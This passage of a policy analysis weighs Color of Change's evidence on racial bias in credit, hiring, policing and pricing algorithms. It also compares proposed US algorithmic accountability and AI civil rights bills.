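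Credit scores are also less accurate for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit records for 50 million people with data on mortgages and personal characteristics. A widely used score was 7% to 9% worse at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers among minority or low-income applicants. Sparse credit files, past defaults and a narrow range of loan types explained about half of the difference. When a person has had few loans, the scoring model has little data, so a lender can mistake a reliable borrower for a risky one. If the lender refuses the loan, the person's file stays sparse, which makes the next application harder too.

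Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. This would require changing the underlying records and not only the software, because separate models for each group barely improved accuracy. The finding supports Color of Change's argument about biased data more strongly than anything the three documents cite on lending.

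Inaccuracy is only part of the explanation. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) found that racial gaps in credit scores appear by age 25 and that differences in missed payments account for most of them. An earlier version of the study found that income and wealth explained at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in missed payments between groups. Where people grew up also mattered. A low score may therefore correctly predict missed payments and also carry forward disadvantages from childhood.

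An algorithm can also err in Black borrowers' favour. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an online lender whose model did not use race or gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, who consequently got relatively cheap loans. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but presumably make loans more expensive for Black borrowers. Auditors could therefore disagree about that change, depending on whether they wanted accurate predictions or equal prices.

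### Tenants, students, patients and job applicants

The documents contain much less evidence about renting. Robinson said that screening systems use opaque information about tenants' pasts to unfairly reject people who can afford the rent. He cited the ACLU but gave no rejection rates by race. Landlords use credit scores, so the inaccuracy that Blattner and Nelson measured probably affects renters too. Robinson also cited racial gaps in homeownership, which matter but are not evidence about software.

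Rejouis wrote that New York City high schools with screening algorithms admitted fewer Black and Latino students. Her argument that attendance and discipline records act as proxies for race is plausible, since illness and harsher punishment affect Black students more. But lower admissions alone do not show how much of the gap the algorithms caused.

Her medical example is more precise. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and a patient became eligible for a transplant when the result fell below 20. Jordan Crowley, who has three white grandparents and one Black grandparent, scored 21 because his doctors entered him as Black. He would have scored 17 as a white patient. The formula used race directly, not through a proxy. Robinson cited 2019 research on a hospital algorithm that required Black patients to be much sicker than white patients before it recommended the same care.

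The hiring examples are mostly about women. Rejouis wrote that Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it "only recommended male applicants". The 2024 agenda said the tool had penalised applicants connected to women's colleges, women's groups "and minority groups". Both cited the same 2018 Reuters story, which reported bias against women but is not evidence of racial bias. Penalising some women's applications is also different from recommending only men. In Rejouis's other two cases, hiring software had failed to advance mothers who had taken time off to raise children.

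The agenda cited a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues, on how language models judge people by their dialect, as evidence of bias against Black people in AI decisions about jobs, health care and criminal justice. The paper is more relevant than the Amazon story because dialect can be a proxy for race, much as a ZIP code can. But it does not show how often employers' actual hiring systems reject Black applicants.

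### Policing and jail

Robinson shared the 2016 coalition's concern that predictive policing turns biased records into biased forecasts. This bias can persist. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police send six patrols to district A and four to district B, and each patrol records ten offences a month. Police will record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. If software assigns patrols in proportion to these records, it will keep sending six to A and four to B indefinitely. If it instead sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime and two to the other, the next month's figures will be 80 and 20.

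Predictive policing software can preserve or increase a bias in crime records, depending on how it uses them to assign patrols. Crimes reported by residents would weaken the feedback loop between records and patrols, because those records depend less on where officers are. Neither Robinson nor the coalition gave a measurement of the effect. The 2024 agenda said that Los Angeles police had dropped two programmes, Operation LASER and PredPol, after it became clear that they discriminated. For this claim, it cited a 2019 news story about the end of a programme, not a study of racial bias.

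The Detroit arrests are better evidence of harm. In February 2023, six officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in front of her children because facial recognition software had wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. Detroit police had also wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match.

Such mistakes can happen even when software is usually right. If a program searches a million photographs and falsely matches 1 in 100,000, it will return about ten innocent people. If its false match rate is three times as high for Black faces, an innocent Black person in the database is three times as likely to become a suspect. Police must then decide whether to rely on the match, so a wrongful arrest usually involves a human failure as well. The agenda cited NIST's 2019 tests of facial recognition software to support its claim of a pattern of false arrests,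 but such tests can only measure how error rates differ between groups, not how many people are wrongfully arrested.

In the agenda's foreword, Allen-Kyle wrote that risk assessments "decide whether people receive bail or rot in jail", but judges usually make that decision, with the score as advice. The agenda cited no study comparing detention before and after courts adopted these tools, so readers cannot tell from it whether the tools put more or fewer people in jail.

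### Software compared with human decisions

The three documents often merge the claims that automated decisions cause harm, that Black people bear more of it, and that software causes more harm than human decisions would. Woodruff's arrest proves the first claim, since a single case is enough to show that harm occurs.

Showing that Black people bear more of the harm requires comparing groups, which the mortgage studies do but the Amazon story and the Detroit arrests do not. Software that treats everyone alike can still harm Black people disproportionately if they are more exposed to it. This would happen if software managed warehouse workers harshly, because Black people hold nearly 25% of warehouse jobs but only 12% of all jobs, according to Color of Change. The organization also reports that automated systems fired more than 300 workers at one Amazon warehouse in Baltimore.

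The documents offer the least evidence for the claim that software is worse than people. Rejouis argued that human oversight is too weak to protect people because reviewers often fail to override a machine. But mortgage lenders do override their software, and this tends to hurt minority applicants. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to reject minority applicants the software had recommended than comparable white applicants, and more likely to approve white applicants it had not recommended. Some of these differences may reflect information missing from the data, but they give no reason to assume that human judgment would narrow the gap.

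Bartlett and colleagues at Berkeley also found evidence in favour of software when they studied rejections. In their data, lenders who dealt with customers in person rejected Black and Latino applicants about 4% more often, while online lenders did not discriminate. This evidence is weaker than their evidence on interest rates because they had to estimate rejected applicants' credit scores from neighbourhood averages. Bhutta and colleagues, who had the actual scores, found no clear sign that online lenders treated minority applicants better.

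Other kinds of software may do worse. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research in which common AI models, trained on past mortgage decisions, reproduced the racial bias in those decisions and added to it. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports that researchers gave language models real loan applications, changing only the applicant's race or credit score, and the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. The researchers also found that these disparities could be eliminated. A lender that replaced its existing software with a language model could therefore introduce a racial bias that the older program did not have, unless it first tested for the bias and corrected it.

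## Bills and campaigns for algorithmic accountability, 2019 to 2026

Outsiders can rarely test a lender's or employer's software because the company holds the data. Color of Change wants Congress to make companies open their systems to inspection. It explained how in a one-page list of legislative principles, which Rejouis attached to the September 2021 comments to NIST.

The list calls for regular, public, independent audits for disparate impact before and after a company starts using an algorithm. Auditors would check for discrimination by race, disability, gender and other traits, including class and criminal record, which federal civil rights law mostly leaves out. Their reports would resemble the financial disclosures companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so campaigners could use them without learning trade secrets.

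Color of Change wanted federal evaluators to do much of the auditing of algorithms. Rejouis distrusted auditors hired by the companies they audit and warned of misreported results "or even industry capture". Color of Change also wanted regulators to have bigger budgets and the power to suspend a discriminatory algorithm and delete the data used to train it.

If the invented lender erased its old loan records, its formula would still take 40 points off everyone in ZIP code B, so the lender would have to change the formula too. A regulator might also want to keep the records as evidence.

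### What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require

The current version of the bill is the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It concerns "critical decisions", which affect a person's access to something important, or its cost or terms. Legisletter's *S. 2164*, a summary of the Senate version, lists education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing and legal services. It does not list policing or criminal courts. The FTC could add further areas, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, which covers the House version.

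The bill covers companies that use software in such decisions if they average more than $50 million in annual receipts, are worth more than $250 million, or hold identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices. For developers that supply these companies, the thresholds are $5 million in receipts or $25 million in value. The bill applies even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the software's output serves as a basis for it.

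The bill's reach also depends on the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks. An American Bar Association article on the 2022 version, summarised in beSpacific's *Algorithmic Accountability Act*, warned that the agency might also lack power over insurers and non-profits, including many hospitals. If so, the bill could cover a for-profit hospital but not a non-profit one using the same software.

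If the invented lender were large enough to qualify and not a bank, it would have to evaluate and document its formula's effects in an impact assessment before using it. The assessment would describe how the lender previously decided applications and any known harm from that method, which might help show whether software does better or worse than people. The lender would have to consult staff and outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, as far as possible, and record its reasons for rejecting any of their advice. It would also document where its loan data came from and assess whether applicants could appeal.

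The lender would then test for "differential performance" by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits. It could use ZIP codes to estimate applicants' race, much as Meta does when it corrects the delivery of housing ads. But the bill gives the company considerable freedom to define good performance. If the lender compared approval rates, it would find the gap between 50% and 70%. If it compared only how accurately the formula predicted default, it might find no difference between the groups. The FTC could prevent this by writing stricter rules.

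A company that found a likely serious harm would have to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it. A company that left the harm in place would have to document a compelling, non-discriminatory reason and explain why no alternative would work. The hypothetical lender might struggle to meet this standard, which is demanding on paper, because it could drop the ZIP code, raise the cutoff and still make 120 loans.

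### Who would see the results

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before putting a new system into use, then another each year. These summaries would include bias test results, any likely harms and the steps taken to reduce them, but would not have to include the company's reasons for leaving a harm in place.

The public would see less. The FTC would publish an annual report on general trends and run a searchable database of companies and the decisions they automate. The database would link to any instructions a company had for appealing and, where possible, give the sources of the data and the types of performance measures used. The bill doesn't require it to show bias test results, so a rejected applicant could find out that a lender used an algorithm but not how often it rejected Black people.

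The FTC would treat violations of the bill as unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general could also sue, but the bill gives individuals no new right to do so. It would create a Bureau of Technology at the FTC with at least 50 staff and allow 25 more enforcement staff elsewhere in the agency. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the rules might not have applied until about December 2030.

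### Four versions, three endorsements

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke have led four versions of the bill. The first, in 2019, required companies to weigh the costs and benefits of "high-risk" systems and assess their risks to privacy and fairness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI*. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2019) said companies would have to "correct any issues" they found, which sounds firmer than the later duty to "attempt" corrections. Color of Change is not among the three supporters named in the office's release, though the release does not present the list as complete.

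Color of Change backed the next three versions:

- **2022:** The sponsors rewrote the bill after consulting dozens of experts and advocacy groups. They clarified which companies and algorithms it covered and gave more detail about the reports, according to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2022). Color of Change appears in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), where its vice president, Arisha Hatch, calls companies' own audits "a first step".
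- **2023:** The sponsors emphasised that the bill would cover generative AI used in critical decisions, as *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023) explains. The *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023) lists Color of Change without a quotation.
- **2025:** Wyden introduced the Senate bill in June and Clarke the House bill in September. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) again listed Color of Change as a supporter.

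Wyden's 2022 summary cited The Markup's mortgage investigation as evidence of "poorly designed mortgage-approval algorithms", according to *Markup Mortgage Industry Investigation Cited in Support of Algorithmic Accountability Bill* (The Markup, 2022). Much like Color of Change, the sponsors were wrong to treat the investigation as evidence about algorithms, because its statistical analysis had not tested lenders' software.

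By the time of the 2022 version, the bill had never got past a committee in either chamber, according to Engadget's *Democratic lawmakers take another stab at AI bias legislation*. LegiScan's *US HB5511* (2025) and *US SB2164* (2025) showed the 2025 House and Senate versions still in their first committees around the start of September 2026. The House bill had 30 cosponsors and the Senate bill had seven, all Democrats. Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

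### The petition's promise

Color of Change tells members in its petition, *Pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act!*, that the bill "will protect us from algorithmic discrimination". This is too strong, because the bill would require companies to look for discrimination and try to reduce it but would not itself outlaw a discriminatory algorithm. Existing civil rights law would still have to do that.

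The petition also says that accountability requires "evaluating algorithms, deleting discriminatory datasets, and suspending the use of discriminatory algorithms". The bill requires only the first of these. The petition says the bill also targets insurance decisions, but insurance is not one of the areas the bill names, and the FTC may have no power over insurers.

In its 2024 agenda, Color of Change dismissed "voluntary AI audits conducted without independent oversight" as a surface-level fix, because companies control the results. The bill would partly address this objection by making assessments compulsory and requiring summaries to go to the FTC, but the company would still choose the tests, run them and write the summary. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one way to consult outsiders.

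The strongest argument for the bill is that it would create evidence. A lender that had to test its formula could no longer claim not to know about the gap, and the FTC could probably use its existing powers to demand the full assessment in an investigation. In 2025, Allen-Kyle called the bill "a necessary step to limit the harms of AI". This description is fairer than the petition's, although the same statement also referred to "stopping" AI from discriminating.

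### Bills that would ban discrimination

Color of Change has supported a stronger local bill, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which Karl Racine, then attorney general of the District of Columbia, proposed in December 2021. It would have banned discriminatory algorithms in education, employment, housing and services such as credit, health care and insurance. According to *AG Racine Introduces Legislation to Stop Discrimination In Automated Decision-Making Tools* (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, 2021), companies would have had to audit their algorithms every year, report the results to the attorney general and explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected. Each violation could have cost up to $10,000, and individuals could have sued.

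Robinson praised the proposal, and Color of Change set up a tool that connected members to their councilmembers by phone (Color of Change, *Call your Councilmember to pass the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act*). The council did not pass the bill before its session ended in 2022, and a version introduced in 2023 also lapsed.

The closest federal equivalent is the AI Civil Rights Act. According to *The AI Civil Rights Act* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), the bill would ban discriminatory algorithms, let individuals sue, and require independent audits before a system goes into use and every year afterwards. It also covers some government decisions, including those on voter eligibility and public benefits (*AI Civil Rights Act Text*, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2025) and, according to Congress.wiki (2025), criminal justice.

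| | Algorithmic Accountability Act | DC bill | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the system | The company | The company | Independent auditors |
| New ban on discriminatory algorithms | No | Yes | Yes |
| New right for individuals to sue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the results | FTC gets summaries; public gets selected details | Attorney general | Public gets summaries |

The AI Civil Rights Act therefore matches Color of Change's 2021 principles much better than the bill in its petition does. The 2024 agenda contains many of the same demands but does not name the Act. A group can support both bills, as the Lawyers' Committee does. Senator Edward Markey introduced the latest Senate version on 2 December 2025, and *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) records a House version from the same day. The Senate bill had made no further progress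 by June 2026.

### Objections and New York City's audit law

Companies often object that audits would expose trade secrets, burden small firms or hold the wrong party responsible. The 2021 principles address the first two objections with reports that leave out proprietary details and with official guidance for start-ups. The Algorithmic Accountability Act goes further to reassure business, exempting most small companies and directing the FTC to minimise commercial risk when it designs the public database.

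Responsibility is harder to assign because an employer may not know how its hiring software works, and the developer may not know how the employer uses it. Rejouis called the argument over which should be liable "a distraction" and proposed duties for both. The developer would keep proxies for race out of the system and test it, and the employer would compare the people who applied with those selected for interview. These duties are sensible as prevention, but a court would still have to decide who pays if both meet them and the software discriminates anyway.

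Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a recent independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to post a summary of it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software plays too small a part in hiring for the law to apply. The federal bill's broader definition would leave less room for this, but the New York figures suggest that an audit requirement needs an agency that checks who must comply.

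### From audits to bans

Color of Change made algorithmic accountability one of six parts of its first Black Tech Agenda, alongside competition, privacy, broadband, net neutrality and disinformation. Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren and Representatives Robin Kelly and Pramila Jayapal endorsed the agenda at its launch, according to Color of Change (2022). In the agenda, Color of Change called self-regulation a "fake solution". It wanted a federal evaluator to conduct and verify assessments, and it wanted companies to suspend discriminatory algorithms until they had removed the risk.

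The 2024 version kept the demand for federal auditors and endorsed "a federal bill such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act". It also called for labels on AI-generated content, notice when AI is used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and a public register of the systems government agencies use.

The 2024 agenda's biggest change concerned criminal justice. The 2022 agenda had sought to stop police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. The 2024 agenda also sought bans on AI that makes or influences decisions in predictive policing, pretrial risk assessment, sentencing and parole. This was stricter than the positions Color of Change had signed on to in 2016 and 2018, when it asked for independent testing and accepted that a pretrial tool might recommend release.

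A ban would also remove any tools that help people get out of jail. The agenda opens with a vision of technology strengthening human judgment in "critical areas like criminal justice", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on AI that merely influences such decisions.

### Pay and prices set by software

In August 2025 Color of Change launched Fair Pay, Fair Price, a campaign against software that it says underpays Black gig workers and overcharges Black customers. The group planned to collect workers' stories, educate the public, pressure companies and lobby state and federal lawmakers (Color of Change, 2025). It also asked members to support the Empowering App-Based Workers Act, introduced in Congress on 24 July 2025. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, wrote the bill. Color of Change says the bill would protect gig workers' pay and hold companies accountable for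 wage discrimination.

Software could produce a racial pay gap without using data on race. Suppose a delivery app predicts the lowest offer each driver will accept, and pays one driver $10 and another $12 for identical trips. If Black drivers have fewer other jobs available, they may accept low offers more often and so receive more of them. Prices could work the same way if an app charged more to customers who rarely compare alternatives.

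The campaign's launch statement includes no measurements of either gap. The 2024 agenda says that Black and Hispanic workers are overrepresented in gig work. This shows that they are more exposed to bad pay systems, but not that the software pays them less than their white colleagues. The agenda also cites the FTC's 2023 lawsuit over Amazon's pricing algorithms and argues that higher prices hurt Black shoppers more because they already face economic hardship. That would be unequal harm from higher prices for everyone, which is different from charging Black customers more.

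Workers' stories can show how a pay system operates, but measuring a racial gap would require records of workers' race and their pay for comparable work. The agenda recommends that regulators make employers report how AI tools affect different racial groups, which could supply some of this evidence. It also recommends that companies disclose variable pricing and the information used to set those prices. For worker protections, it cites Seattle's rules as a model, including 14 days' notice before an app deactivates an account, human review and a right to appeal.

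### State laws and federal override

Much of the 2024 agenda relies on states and cities. Besides Seattle's rules, it praises an Illinois law that lets people sue over misuse of their biometric data and a California law on deleting personal data. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would expressly leave state and local laws like these in place.

Other federal proposals would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not itself repeal them. In August 2026 civil rights advocates were still warning that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI, as Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next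 Front*. With the Algorithmic Accountability Act still in committee, an override could remove state protections before Congress replaced them.
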